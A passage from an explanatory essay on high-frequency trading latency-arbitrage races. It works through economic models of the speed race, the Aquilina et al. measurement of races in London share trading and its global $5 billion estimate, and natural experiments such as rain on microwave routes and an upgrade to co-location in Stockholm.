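Spending equals the prize only if all firms pay the same for speed. Suppose instead that the five firms pay 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 cents a minute, perhaps because some have better engineers or bought good tower sites early. Any other firm would have to pay at least 5 cents. Each of the five still earns 5 cents from the race, so the firm with the highest costs breaks even and the other four keep 10 cents between them. Total spending is 15 cents, while the prize is still 25.

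Budish and colleagues concede in a footnote that the prize exceeds the spending when firms' costs differ. The other half of the result still holds, and investors pay the full 25 cents, because a firm's equipment costs the same whether it provides quotes or snipes them.

Real firms surely differ. David Taylor, the equipment supplier, described the group at the top as small and stable, which isn't what you would expect if anybody could buy the same speed at the same price. High profits at a few trading firms are therefore consistent with the model, though they are evidence that firms don't spend the whole prize on the race.

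The waste is also smaller than the spending, because inflated rents for tower sites mostly transfer money. If 1 cent of the 5 cents each firm spends per minute is inflated rent, five firms spend 25 cents a minute but waste only 20. Measuring the prize would therefore show roughly what investors lose, but it would give only an upper limit on the spending, and the waste would be less than the spending.

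### What early news is worth

Calling the spending a waste also assumes that nobody outside the race benefits from it. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, worked out when that is true. He distinguished discovery from foreknowledge. Discovery means finding out something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the properties of a new alloy. Foreknowledge means learning early what everybody will soon know anyway, such as tomorrow's weather. A trading firm that gets the Chicago price a microsecond before its rivals has an extreme form of foreknowledge.

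In Hirshleifer's main example, everybody will have 200 units of corn next year if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad, and people can trade claims on either outcome. A claim on one unit in a good year trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim on one unit in a bad year trades for 0.5. One person secretly learns that the year will be good. Her 80 bad-year claims are now worthless, but nobody else knows that, so she sells them for 40 units of today's corn and buys 133 more good-year claims. She ends up with 333 units instead of 200. Her knowledge doesn't make the harvest any bigger, so the extra 133 units come from her neighbours.

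Hirshleifer then asks how much the whole community should pay to learn the same thing in advance, and answers "None at all!" Prices would change as soon as the news was out, but since everybody owns the same amount and wants the same things, nobody could gain by trading. He compares paying for such news to mining gold for use as money. A larger stock of gold only raises prices, so the mining is a waste.

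Public foreknowledge becomes valuable once people can decide what to produce. Suppose each person can give up one unit of corn today to get 2.5 more units next year, but must choose between a crop that grows only if the year is good and one that grows only if it is bad. At the original prices the bad-year crop is worth 1.25 units and the good-year crop only 0.75, so everybody plants for a bad year. If the community learns in time that the year will be good, everybody switches to the good-year crop and the harvest is larger.

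While the news stays secret, it still does no good, because it doesn't change what anybody grows. Someone who knows the year will be good plants for a bad year like everyone else, because she can get rich by selling the claim for 1.25 units to somebody who doesn't know.

Early news is therefore useful to society only if it reaches people in time to change what they produce. A price that adjusts a few microseconds sooner almost certainly won't change what anyone produces, but a month of research into a drug company's trials easily could. Hirshleifer says that where production is possible, people may or may not spend too much on information.

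His argument alone doesn't explain the speed race. The woman with the corn profits because she is the only one who knows. If ten people had learned the secret, competition among them would have moved the prices and left less for each. In the speed race, all the serious firms know, and they still profit because the exchange processes their messages one at a time. Budish and colleagues add this processing to the explanation, along with the entry of new firms, which turns the profit into spending.

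Hirshleifer also shows how competitors could spend more than the prize is worth. In his example, it costs $100 to stage a horse race, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 in bets, which wouldn't pay for the race. But several owners, each sure of his own horse, will share the cost. Trading firms could make the same mistake. In the example with a 25-cent prize, if six firms each expect to win one race in five, all six will buy speed, spending a total of 30 cents a minute. Firms that keep losing money eventually leave, but this could take years in an industry where nobody publishes their results.

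### When speed helps investors

In the model of Budish and colleagues, investors gain nothing from speed because they already know where the best price is. Finding that price may be much harder in a market with 16 exchanges. In the model of Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015), *Equilibrium fast trading*, a fast connection helps an institution find attractive quotes scattered across many venues. This produces a real gain because trades take place that would otherwise have failed.

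The same connection also brings its owner news before slower traders get it, so the slower traders lose money. An institution deciding whether to buy speed counts its own gain and ignores the losses of others, so institutions together buy too much. Some investment in speed is still worthwhile, however. Biais and colleagues find that a complete ban on fast trading does worse than offering two kinds of market, one open to fast traders and one closed to them. They find that the best policy is a single market for everybody, with a tax on investment in speed that makes buyers pay for the harm they do to others.

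A tax would work differently in the model of Budish and colleagues. Suppose the government adds 7.5 cents a minute to the 5 cents that speed costs each firm in the example. At 12.5 cents, only two firms enter. They spend 10 cents a minute on equipment and pay 15 cents in tax, and investors still pay 25. The tax turns most of the waste into public revenue but doesn't lower the spread. Whether investors would gain from such a tax therefore depends on whether the buyers of speed are institutions that harm slower investors or trading firms that mainly take from one another.

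The two models also differ in how the race spreads. In the truce table, each extra fast rival makes speed less attractive, so entry tapers off. In a working-paper version, Biais and colleagues pointed out that speed can instead become more attractive as more institutions become fast, because the remaining slow ones get worse prices. This can produce waves of investment just to keep up. In a still earlier version, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (2011), Biais, Foucault and Moinas concluded that investment pays better for large institutions than for small ones because much of the cost is fixed, so the slow traders who lose are mostly small.

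Exchanges, like traders, can get faster. The final version of *Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2017) studies the time between sending a message and the exchange processing it. After news, the provider's cancellation and the snipers' orders are all on their way to the exchange. If the exchange is slow, an investor may arrive in the meantime and trade with the quote first. If it is fast, this rarely happens, and the provider faces almost only snipers, whom the paper calls bandits, after news. The provider widens the spread to make up for the lost business with investors.

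A faster exchange also makes trading safer for the firms, because it leaves less time for a second piece of news to arrive while an order is in transit and turn an expected profit into a loss. If firms dislike losses more than they like equal gains, they will accept a narrower spread in return for the lower risk. Menkveld and Zoican prove that a faster exchange narrows the spread when news is frequent compared with investors, because the safety effect is then stronger, and widens it when news is infrequent. But if firms are so cautious that their snipers sometimes hold back for fear of a second piece of news, a faster exchange always widens the spread.

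Their formula connects neatly with the earlier example. If firms weigh gains and losses equally, half the spread is

h = J × K/(K + A) × (2 − δA)/(2 + δA)

where δ is the exchange's delay. With no delay, 3-cent jumps, 10 jumps and 50 investors a minute, h is half a cent, exactly as in the model of Budish and colleagues. With a delay of one millisecond it is lower by less than a tenth of one per cent. So speeding up an exchange that is already this fast would hardly change what investors pay in a steady market.

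Trading isn't steady, though. If the same 50 investors and 10 jumps all came within one second, removing the millisecond would widen the spread by about 5 per cent. Menkveld and Zoican made this point in their draft, where a change of a few milliseconds has a real effect only because trades cluster in short bursts.

Caution among the firms also overturns Budish and colleagues' result that the spread does not depend on the number of firms. Suppose the exchange has no delay, but each firm counts a loss as twice as bad as an equal gain. The same model then gives a spread of 1.59 cents with five firms and 1.65 cents with ten. The spread widens because the provider suffers the losses and the extra snipers make them more frequent. If cheaper speed attracted more firms, it would therefore raise investors' costs slightly.

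Speed can help investors much more when some traders know things that others don't. Suppose an analyst learns that a share is worth more than its price and starts buying it on several exchanges. If providers are slow, she can buy from all of them before any react. If they are fast, they see her first purchase and cancel their remaining quotes. They lose less to informed traders like her and can charge everybody else a narrower spread. Baldauf and Mollner build their model around this effect in *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* (2020). Faster trading lowers the spread, but informed traders have less time to profit from what they know, so they produce less information.

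By Hirshleifer's test, that loss matters to society if the analyst's research would have helped a company's managers or lenders judge what to build, but very little if she was only trying to guess next week's earnings a few days before the announcement. Studies of trading costs alone capture the narrower spread but miss the research that was never done, so they will tend to make speed look better than it is.

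The gain in Baldauf and Mollner's model still does not justify the race in its present form, because they find that under the usual limit order book, fast trading leaves the market with a worse combination of spreads and information than it could have. Sniping is again part of the problem, and either batch auctions or a small delay on every message except cancellations would fix it. In the earlier example, the delay would ensure that the provider's cancellation always arrives first, so snipers would win nothing and a fast connection would no longer be worth 5 cents a minute to them. The provider would have no losses to recover, and competition would bring the 1-cent spread down to zero. In a real market some spread would remain, because providers would still lose money to the analyst.

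## Measuring the races directly

Budish and colleagues began by comparing the prices of the S&P 500 future in Chicago and the largest fund that holds the same shares, from 2005 to 2011. They counted an opportunity whenever the two prices moved far enough apart for a trader to profit by buying one asset and selling the other, and they timed how long it lasted. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011.

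A typical opportunity paid about 0.08 index points per unit traded both early and late in the period, even though firms had become fourteen times faster at closing the gap. On the most heavily traded contract, which pays $50 per index point, that comes to $4 per contract. If competition in speed had been reducing the profit, it should have shrunk as the gaps became shorter. The number of opportunities did vary considerably, but it followed market volatility rather than technological progress, as the model predicts.

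"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" estimates that arbitrage between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and an S&P 500 fund in New York was worth about $75 million a year. Even a firm that won every race would have needed four years to earn back the $300 million that Spread Networks spent on its cable, so the cable's customers must have been counting on other trades as well. A jump in the Chicago future makes quotes in many securities stale at once. Nobody has a list of all the pairs worth racing over or knows how much each one pays, so multiplying $75 million by a guess at the number of pairs would not give a useful total. Price data also show only that a gap opened and closed, not whether ten firms raced to close it or one firm noticed it alone.

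Aquilina and colleagues explain why earlier attempts to get closer to a total failed. Wah (2016) compared the prices of the same share on different American exchanges. Some of those gaps close before any signal could cross between the exchanges, and others come from clocks that are out of sync, so the sum of the gaps is only an upper limit. Baron and colleagues (2019) calculated the total profits of HFT firms in Swedish shares and found that the faster ones earned more, but they did not estimate how much of the profit came from stale quotes. An earlier team that included Aquilina estimated potential profits of about £4.2 million a year in British dark pools, private trading venues that copy their prices from public exchanges, but that figure covered only one kind of trade in one kind of venue.

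### The messages that failed

A sniper usually sends an immediate-or-cancel order, which trades at once or not at all. If someone else has already taken the quote, the exchange replies that the order has expired. A provider who tries to cancel too late gets a similar reply. These failed attempts don't change the order book, so they don't appear in ordinary market data. But the exchange's own message data include them, with the time and sender, so a researcher with access to that data can see who lost.

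Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, which used its legal powers to get these data from the London Stock Exchange. The sample covers shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in Britain, from 17 August to 16 October 2015. After dropping one day with corrupted records, Aquilina and colleagues had 43 trading days and about 2.2 billion messages, or roughly 150,000 per share per day. As far as they know, nobody had used such data for research before.

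A device just outside the exchange's firewall recorded the time of every message on its way in and out. This is the right place to judge who won a race, because everything a firm spends on speed gets its message to that point sooner, and after that the exchange's own machines determine how long it takes. The device used a single clock, so the order of arrival is reliable to the microsecond.

### Four tests for a race

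Aquilina and colleagues count a burst of messages as a race if it passes four tests:

1. At least two participants act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
2. At least one of them tries to take the quote, while the rest try to take it or cancel it.
3. At least one attempt succeeds and at least one fails.
4. They all act at the same time.

The last test is the difficult one, because no two messages arrive at exactly the same time if the clock is precise enough. Two messages therefore counted as simultaneous if the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The London exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest trading firms needed at least another 29 microseconds to respond. If a second message arrived 100 microseconds after the first, its sender could not have known about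 the first and must have been reacting to something earlier, presumably the same news. If it arrived 300 microseconds later, it might have been a response, so it didn't count.

The window depended on how long the exchange took in each case. It averaged about 200 microseconds, and the researchers capped it at 500, because in a longer interval the second sender might have seen fresh news from another market.

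Two unrelated messages could also land in the same window by chance. The researchers calculated how often this would happen if traders sent the same number of messages at random times. For an average share in the FTSE 100 (the hundred largest companies), about 1.4 pairs a day would fall within 200 microseconds of each other. Even if the whole day were as busy as its busiest half-hour and the window were 500 microseconds, there would be only about 13. The researchers found 537 races a day, so chance explains very few of them.

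The tests don't identify the news that set off a race, and some races may have started without any. In about 12 per cent of races, the best price in the share's own order book had moved within the previous 100 microseconds in the direction that would make the quote more attractive. This fits a theory by Li, Wang and Ye (2020) in which an institution's trading program posts a generous offer and fast firms race to accept it. The institution loses something in such a race, but its quote was generous from the start rather than stale.

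### Two pounds at a time

FTSE 100 shares averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. Shares in the next 250 companies averaged about 70, and the least traded quarter of those had almost none. Across all 350 shares there were about 71,000 races on an average day and 144,000 on the busiest.

The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost, because messages enter through several gateways and some can be slightly slower than others. Aquilina and colleagues compare this to choosing the wrong queue at a supermarket.

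The races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for about 22 per cent of its daily trading volume.

To value a race, the researchers compared the price the winner got with the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell ten seconds later. If a sniper bought at 500 pence and the midpoint ten seconds later was 500.2, the race was worth 0.2 pence a share. The average race was worth about half a tick (the smallest step by which a price can move) a share, or a little under £2 in total. In the FTSE 100, only one race in ten was worth more than about £8.

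Winning a race was often unprofitable. Ten seconds after a race, 29 per cent of winners were losing money on the trade, and 8 per cent had been losing money for all ten seconds, so real signals are less reliable than the one in the model. Winners still did far better than HFT firms do on ordinary trades, judging by a statement from Virtu's chief executive that 51 or 52 per cent of the firm's trades made money.

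The choice of ten seconds moderately affects the result. The average FTSE 100 race is worth £1.95 when measured after ten seconds, £1.72 after one second, and £1.42 after a tenth of a second. Prices take a while to settle after a race, but a longer wait mixes in more unrelated news.

### Six firms

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and one of the same six came second in about 85 per cent of FTSE 100 races. The most successful firm won 21 per cent and came second in another 18 per cent. No single firm was reliably fastest, but a firm outside the leading six rarely won. At about that time, the head of an American HFT firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were on the "lead lap" in the United States.

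The typical race had three participants. In the basic model, one of the three is the provider trying to cancel its quote, and it would succeed a third of the time. In London, cancellations won only about 10 per cent of races, mainly because providers often didn't try to cancel. Firms outside the top six attempted to cancel in fewer than 8 per cent of the races over their quotes, compared with 35 per cent for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a slower firm realises its quote is stale, it has already received notice that somebody has taken it.

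The table divides the trading volume in races according to who took the quote and who had posted it.

| Who took the quote | A top-six firm had posted it | Somebody else had posted it |
|---|---|---|
| A top-six firm | 32% | 48% |
| Somebody else | 11% | 10% |

Nearly half of the volume consisted of the fastest firms taking quotes from everybody else. MacKenzie could still be right that the firms on both sides of a stale quote are usually HFT firms, because some of the slower participants may be HFT firms too. But the six fastest firms played different roles. Four of them took five times as much liquidity in races as they provided, while the other two provided more than they took and made most of the successful cancellations.

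In the model, slow firms can keep posting quotes even though fast firms snipe them. In the earlier example, investors pay the provider 25 cents a minute and the prize is also 25 cents, so a slow provider who loses every race still breaks even.

The London prices support the claim that sniping costs providers money. Ten seconds after a trade, the firm that had posted the quote was down 1.8 basis points on average if the trade was part of a race, and up 0.2 if it wasn't. The top six firms lost almost as much as the others when their quotes were taken in a race, so being fast helped a firm cancel some quotes in time but barely reduced its losses on the ones it failed to cancel.

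### From half a basis point to 17 per cent

Together, the races in all 350 shares were worth about £132,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues divide this by the value of all the shares traded to get what they call the latency arbitrage tax, which is 0.42 basis points, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. About a fifth of the trading took place in the races themselves, and the winners of races collect this tax rather than pay it. Excluding the trading in races raises the figure to 0.53 basis points.

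Investors paid about 3.2 basis points to trade immediately, the real-world counterpart of h, the half-spread in the model. Dividing 0.53 by 3.2 gives 17 per cent, the researchers' estimate of how much cheaper immediate trading would be without latency arbitrage.

It isn't obvious that this division should give the right answer, because real providers also lose money to traders with private information, and those losses change when the spread changes. The earlier example shows why it works. Take the same 50 investors and 10 public jumps of 3 cents a minute, and add 15 traders a minute who privately know that the price is wrong by 3 cents. The provider now has to cover 25 losing trades:

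50h = 25 × (3 − h)

This gives h = 1 cent. Snipers make 2 cents on each of the 10 public jumps, or 20 cents a minute. Outside the races, the provider collects 1 cent from each of the 50 investors and 15 informed traders, or 65 cents. The snipers' 20 cents is 31 per cent of that. Without snipers, the condition becomes 50h = 15 × (3 − h), and h falls by the same 31 per cent, to 0.69 cents.

The 17 per cent figure is therefore a prediction from measured quantities. Nobody has tested it by stopping the races in London. It assumes that competition makes providers pass on all their savings and that spreads can narrow freely. Where the spread is already one tick wide, it can't narrow, and investors would benefit from larger quotes instead of better prices.

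The same paper also gives a figure of 33 per cent, which is easy to confuse with this one. That figure is the whole price movement around races as a share of what investors pay to trade. A sniper keeps only part of that movement because it has to pay the half-spread too.

### How much depends on the window

Aquilina and colleagues repeated the analysis with fixed time limits instead of one that depended on the exchange's processing time, and with stricter requirements for the number of participants. Changing the time limit affected the results more than any other change they tested.

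| What counts as a race | Share of trading volume | Tax on all trading (basis points) | Predicted cut in the cost of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more participants within 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| Three or more within the main window | 12% | 0.29 | 10% |
| Two or more within the main window | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| Two or more within 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| Two or more within 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

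The 50-microsecond window is too strict, since almost half of the winning margins in the main analysis were longer than that. The 3-millisecond window reasonably includes good firms that are not among the fastest, but it also gives a firm plenty of time to see the first trade and respond to it. The main window is easier to defend because it is designed to exclude such responses.

It probably misses some races as well. A firm that sees in the order book that it is too late may not send a message, and a race with no failed message can't be detected even in these data. The true figure is therefore more likely to be above 0.42 than far below it, though we can't tell from the data how far above.

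### From London to the world

Trading volume explains 81 per cent of the variation in race profits across the 43 days, so the tax was a fairly constant share of trading. It rose from about 0.40 basis points on a calm day to 0.50 on a very volatile one. Applying these rates to all British share trading, including trading on other exchanges, gives estimated race profits of £51 million to £63 million a year for 2014 to 2018.

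The global figure comes from the same multiplication, using trading volumes that the World Federation of Exchanges collects from nearly all the world's exchange groups. A rate of 0.42 basis points gives $4.8 billion for 2018, which implies about $114 trillion of trading. Adjusting for that year's calmer markets lowers the estimate to $4.7 billion. The lowest and highest rates in the table above give $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets busier and more volatile, the estimate rises to $7 billion, with a range of $3.1 billion to $11.4 billion.

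Aquilina and colleagues present this as a rough indication of scale and list several reasons for caution. The calculation ignores differences between countries in how many exchanges compete for the same shares, how much people trade index funds, and how far apart the markets are. Some exchanges include their opening and closing auctions in the volumes they report, which pushes the estimate up. The volumes also leave out dark pools, where latency arbitrage occurs too, and this pushes it down.

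The three largest American exchange groups account for about $2.7 billion of the total, so well over half of the estimate concerns a country where the researchers observed no races. The true American rate could easily be higher, because the same share trades on many more exchanges there than in Britain. Another $600 million or so comes from Shanghai and Shenzhen, where investors generally can't sell shares on the day they buy them, so a rate measured in London may not apply well there. The real uncertainty is wider than the range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, which accounts for uncertainty about what counts as a race in London but not for possible differences between countries.

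The estimate includes only shares and funds that trade like shares, not futures, government bonds, currencies or options. The total for all markets must be larger, but nobody has measured it.

The $5 billion is the prize in the arms race, meaning what the winners of races gain before they pay for cables, chips and staff, though people often quote it as the cost. The London data don't include those expenses. Firms may spend less than the prize, and only part of what they spend may be wasted. The January 2020 version of the paper gives figures for one expense, staff pay. Virtu reported average pay of about $445,000 per employee in 2018, and the accounts of Jump's European arm imply about $557,000. The accounts don't separate pay for making trading systems faster from pay for other work.

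### Myth or rigged

The London data show that latency arbitrage is widespread by any ordinary standard, because it happens once a minute in every large share and accounts for a fifth of all trading. This disproves Bill Harts's claim that widespread latency arbitrage is a myth, which no one could disprove when he made it.

His view is more defensible as a claim about small investors. If a saver has £100,000 in a fund that replaces all its shares once a year, the fund sells and buys £200,000 of shares on the saver's behalf. At 0.53 basis points, the races cost that saver about £11 a year. Aquilina and colleagues agree that households needn't worry about the tax when they plan for retirement. However, a fund manager that trades £10 billion of shares a year loses about £530,000 and would have reason to care.

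The evidence fits "badly designed" better than Michael Lewis's word "rigged", which suggests that insiders arranged the market for their own benefit. The winning firms act on public news under rules that apply to everyone, and any firm can rent space in the same data centre. A handful of firms do collect most of the profit from the races, largely from slower participants, and the researchers point out that these firms have good reason to defend the present rules. But the data can't show why exchanges chose those rules.

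People who think the problem is small could also cite a study by Bartlett and McCrary, discussed in *Engineered Simultaneity* (Borrill, 2026), which found gains of only $14.4 million on $3.7 trillion of American trading. That is about 0.04 basis points, a tenth of the London rate. The two results don't conflict, because they measure different things. In the United States, a central processor combines quotes from all exchanges into an official best price. In Bartlett and McCrary's data, from 2015 and 2016, its updates arrived about 1.1 milliseconds late, while traders with direct connections saw changes within tens of microseconds. The $14.4 million is what traders gained from differences between the official price and the faster one. London has no such official price. Its races are among firms that all have fast connections, and eliminating the American processor's delay would not end them.

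A small total can also come from very one-sided trading. Borrill cites research finding that HFT firms were on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of the trades at stale prices in British dark pools.

### What newer data can add

The main results, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2022, are based on messages from 2015. In a September 2026 review of the field, Aldridge still relies on these results for the size of the races, and Borrill still gives $5 billion as the global total that November.

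In the closest replication of the London study, done for Japan's financial regulator, Ohyama, Fukuyama and Kakushichi (2022) applied the same approach to about 4,000 securities on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over five trading days in September 2021. They also found races, which makes it unlikely that London's rules or mix of firms caused the races there. Five days are too few to show how the prize changes over time.

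Machines have become much faster since then. The quickest reaction in the London data took 29 microseconds. On Deutsche Börse's system in 2025, the minimum was 2.8 microseconds, according to *Latency & Performance*, an online guide. The comparison is loose because the exchanges are different. Anyone repeating the London study today would still have to work out a new window, because in 200 microseconds a modern firm could see the first trade, respond to it and respond again to what happened next. Reaction times don't show whether the prize has changed.

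Researchers without access to failed messages have looked for signs of races in public data. Maciejewski studied more than a year of trading in Nasdaq index futures and found that the Chicago exchange often handled consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond. The pattern that followed trades looked like a race. He leaves open why the orders arrived so close together, and he could not have determined this from his data, which don't include failed orders.

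*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) has the same difficulty. In its data, about a quarter of order-book events followed the previous event sooner than anybody could have reacted to it. This share can't serve as a new estimate of trading in races, although it seems close to the London figure. It includes all kinds of order-book changes, some of which were close together only by chance. The public record also omits every loser, so it understates how many firms were competing. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows the size of either.

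Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) studied a longer period in *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*. Using Nasdaq data from 2009 that identified which trades in 120 shares involved HFT firms, they trained a machine-learning model to recognise the same activity from public figures such as volume and volatility. They applied it to 8,314 American shares from 2010 to 2023. When there were more stale quotes to exploit, HFT firms took more quotes and provided fewer, as the theory of sniping predicts. They also report that HFT firms took more quotes in the years before 2020 but provided only slightly more.

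This suggests that sniping did not fade after 2015, at least in the United States. But HFT firms take quotes for many reasons, and the model doesn't separate races from their other trades. It also relies on patterns learned from 2009 data. Ibikunle and colleagues tested whether such patterns go out of date, using shares in Paris, where they could identify HFT firms directly. A model trained on 2009 data worked as well for 2017 as for 2010. The measure can therefore track changes in behaviour quite well, but it doesn't show how much money firms make from winning races.

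Anyone can update the $5 billion estimate by multiplying the London rate by a more recent trading volume, as Aquilina and colleagues did for 2020. Measuring a new rate requires message data. The researchers spent about three years on theirs, and the final run of their program took 24 days on a 128-core server. They promised to publish the program so that others could work faster, but they say the data would still be hard to get because most regulators don't collect failed messages and exchanges don't store them consistently.

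## What happens when some traders become faster

The London data show how much fast firms win from races, but not what would happen to everybody else if those firms were slower. Comparing shares that have more and less fast trading wouldn't settle this, because fast firms prefer shares in large companies, which people already trade heavily and cheaply. These shares would have narrower spreads even if speed had no effect on spreads. Economists have therefore looked for events that changed some traders' speed for reasons unrelated to spreads.

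In most of the studies, investors' costs changed when some traders became faster, falling in some cases and rising in others. Their costs would not have changed if extra speed only decided which firm won each race.

### Computers in place of people

The strongest evidence that automation helps investors comes from the New York Stock Exchange. Before 2003, its specialists, the people who ran trading in each share, sent out the best current prices by hand. Early that year the exchange began publishing a new quote automatically whenever its order book changed. It moved shares to this system, called autoquote, in stages. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) could therefore compare shares that had already switched with those that had not.

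Autoquote gave trading programs quicker feedback, and they responded by sending more messages. Hendershott and colleagues found that spreads narrowed and adverse selection fell, especially in large companies' shares. Adverse selection is the loss a liquidity provider makes by trading with people who know something it doesn't, or who learn it sooner. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), also reports that trades accounted for less of the movement in prices and that quotes became more informative. Providers were more often updating their quotes before anyone could trade against outdated prices.

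Because autoquote started in stages, a general change in the market in 2003 is unlikely to explain the result. But autoquote also gave people fresher prices, so some of the gain may have come from their better decisions rather than from the programs.

*Fast and furious* (Rzayev, Ibikunle and Steffen) cites the autoquote study as evidence that speed improves liquidity, meaning how cheaply and in what quantity people can trade. But autoquote removed a manual step for the whole market, while a firm that buys a faster link hopes to get ahead of its rivals.

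The microseconds that firms saved in 2013 were also a much smaller saving than the time computers saved in 2003, so investors could have gained a great deal from the computers and almost nothing from the microseconds. In the earlier example, with 10 price jumps a minute, about 15 per cent of investors would arrive while a quote was stale if quotes stayed stale for a second after each jump. If quotes stayed stale for only a millisecond, the figure would already be down to about 0.02 per cent.

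### Rain between Chicago and New Jersey

The best-known study of the race itself uses the weather as evidence. For about two years after the first microwave network between Chicago and New Jersey opened, only a small group of firms could use microwaves, because the American communications regulator restricted licences, citing congested airwaves. Heavy rain or snow anywhere along the route forced these firms back onto fibre, and they lost their speed advantage until the weather cleared.

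Shkilko and Sokolov (2016), in *Every cloud has a silver lining*, matched readings taken every 15 minutes at 83 weather stations with trading in the 100 most active American exchange-traded funds in 2011 and 2012. Precipitation was heavy in about a tenth of the intervals, and a typical episode lasted 49 minutes. They compared the same funds in wet and dry periods, after allowing for how volatile investors expected the market to be. When it rained, prices in New Jersey responded to news from Chicago two milliseconds later than usual, which is the difference in transmission time between microwave and fibre.

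Rain also made trading cheaper. In the 15 seconds after a trade, prices moved against the provider by about 7 per cent less in heavy precipitation than at other times. In the version published in 2020, Shkilko and Sokolov report that adverse selection fell by up to 6.7 per cent and trading costs by up to 5.2 per cent. Buying and then selling one share of these funds cost investors 1.9 cents on average, so rain saved them at most about a tenth of a cent.

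Bad weather might affect trading in other ways, such as by making traders gloomy and slow. Shkilko and Sokolov therefore looked at periods when both ends of the route were nearly dry but it rained heavily in Ohio, which every network crosses but where few financial firms have offices. They still found the effect. Rain over Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, far from the towers, had no effect. Rain on the route also did not change trading costs in the Chicago futures, as one would expect, because news about share indexes usually starts in Chicago and travels east.

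Many of the most active funds already had a spread of one cent, the smallest the rules allow. In those funds, providers offered more shares at the same price instead of narrowing the spread. The number of trades fell during rain, which fits the idea that many of the missing trades were snipes.

The basic model of Budish and colleagues doesn't predict cheaper trading in the rain. In that model a provider's speed doesn't affect its spread, but this assumes that firms can switch between quoting and sniping. A firm whose programs only post quotes can't turn itself into a sniper during a 49-minute shower. Suppose that such firms compete to provide quotes, that they normally lose all ten races a minute, and that rain makes them exactly as fast as four snipers. They now lose eight races, and the condition for the spread becomes

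50h = 8 × (3 − h)

The spread falls from 1 cent to 0.83.

When it rained, trading costs fell by more than providers' losses did, so providers earned less per trade. Shkilko and Sokolov suggest that firms that normally stay out of the way of microwave traders offered better prices, or that the microwave traders started posting quotes. Their data don't identify who posted each quote, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

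The main weakness is that the episodes are short. Firms keep their towers and staff when it rains, and 49 minutes may not be long enough for everybody to adjust. Rain also takes away a few firms' lead rather than slowing everyone equally, so the result is compatible with the theoretical claim that an equal slowdown would leave investors' costs unchanged.

### When everyone could buy the signal

A longer test began in the winter of 2012–13, when one microwave company stopped selling bandwidth to a few traders and began sending the latest prices between Chicago and New York to anyone who paid a modest subscription. Other companies soon copied it. From then on, rain had no measurable effect on spreads, adverse selection or the amount of trading, which is strong evidence that the earlier effect came from unequal access.

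Shkilko and Sokolov also compared September to November 2012 with February to April 2013. Spreads, adverse selection and volatility fell, and trading volume rose in the sample of 100 funds. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rain, because it has no group of funds that the new service did not affect. Anything else that made trading cheaper that winter, apart from lower expected volatility, would look like an effect of the subscriptions.

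Harts, the lobbyist who called widespread latency arbitrage a myth, concluded from this research that microwaves did some harm while only a few firms had them, and that the spread of the technology then restored the market "rain or shine". The second claim is a fair reading of the results. But the data in the November 2016 draft begin in January 2011, after the first microwave network had opened, so they can't show whether trading in 2013 was as cheap as it would have been without microwaves. Equal access also lasts only until somebody finds a faster link, and Shkilko and Sokolov note that American traders were already moving from microwaves to costlier laser links.

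### A faster connection in Stockholm

In September 2012 the Stockholm exchange introduced a new level of co-location that cut the time between sending an order and receiving confirmation by more than 20 per cent compared with its previous best service. Any firm willing to pay could have it. In *Trading Fast and Slow*, Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2015) found that the buyers were mainly market makers, and that trading became cheaper even for firms that didn't co-locate.

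After the upgrade, the average spread fell by 2 per cent. Brogaard and colleagues calculate that this lowered the spread on a trade of 500,000 Swedish kronor from 420 kronor to 412, a difference of 0.16 basis points. The quantity on offer at the best prices rose by 8 per cent. The average trade value needed to move the price rose from 761,000 kronor to 822,000.

Market makers used the new connection partly to cancel stale quotes in time, but they benefited more from using it to manage their inventory, the shares they have bought and not yet sold. A market maker who holds a lot of shares usually bids less for additional shares. With a faster connection, the market makers in Stockholm kept bidding at the best price even when they held a lot. The basic model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that holding shares costs nothing.

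It is unclear how much of the 2 per cent came from the upgrade. A 2013 draft by Brogaard and colleagues compares trading in 30 large shares from 20 August to 14 September with trading from 1 to 26 October. On 27 September, between the two periods, the exchange began letting traders change the price of a standing offer instead of having to cancel and replace it. That change would also have helped market makers keep their quotes up to date. The draft is also limited because the exchange handled only about 60 per cent of trading in these shares, and because the researchers knew which firms had co-located on one date in December but not when each had signed up.

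In the draft, firms outside the data centre suffered more adverse selection after the upgrade, although the published article reports that liquidity improved for them. Both can be true because a slow firm benefits from a narrower spread when it accepts other traders' quotes, but when it posts its own, faster traders can more easily trade against those quotes before it can update them.

Other upgrades have given mixed results. Boehmer, Fong and Wu studied the arrival of co-location at 39 exchanges and found better liquidity but more volatility. Frino, Mollica and Webb found narrower spreads after co-location began in Australia. Gai, Yao and Ye found that after two speed improvements at Nasdaq in 2010, spreads stayed the same and the quantity on offer fell. Menkveld and Zoican found that adverse selection rose after the Nordic exchanges, including Stockholm, installed a faster trading system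 in 2010. Two upgrades at the Stockholm exchange, less than three years apart, therefore seem to have had opposite effects on liquidity providers' losses.

### Who used the speed, and for what

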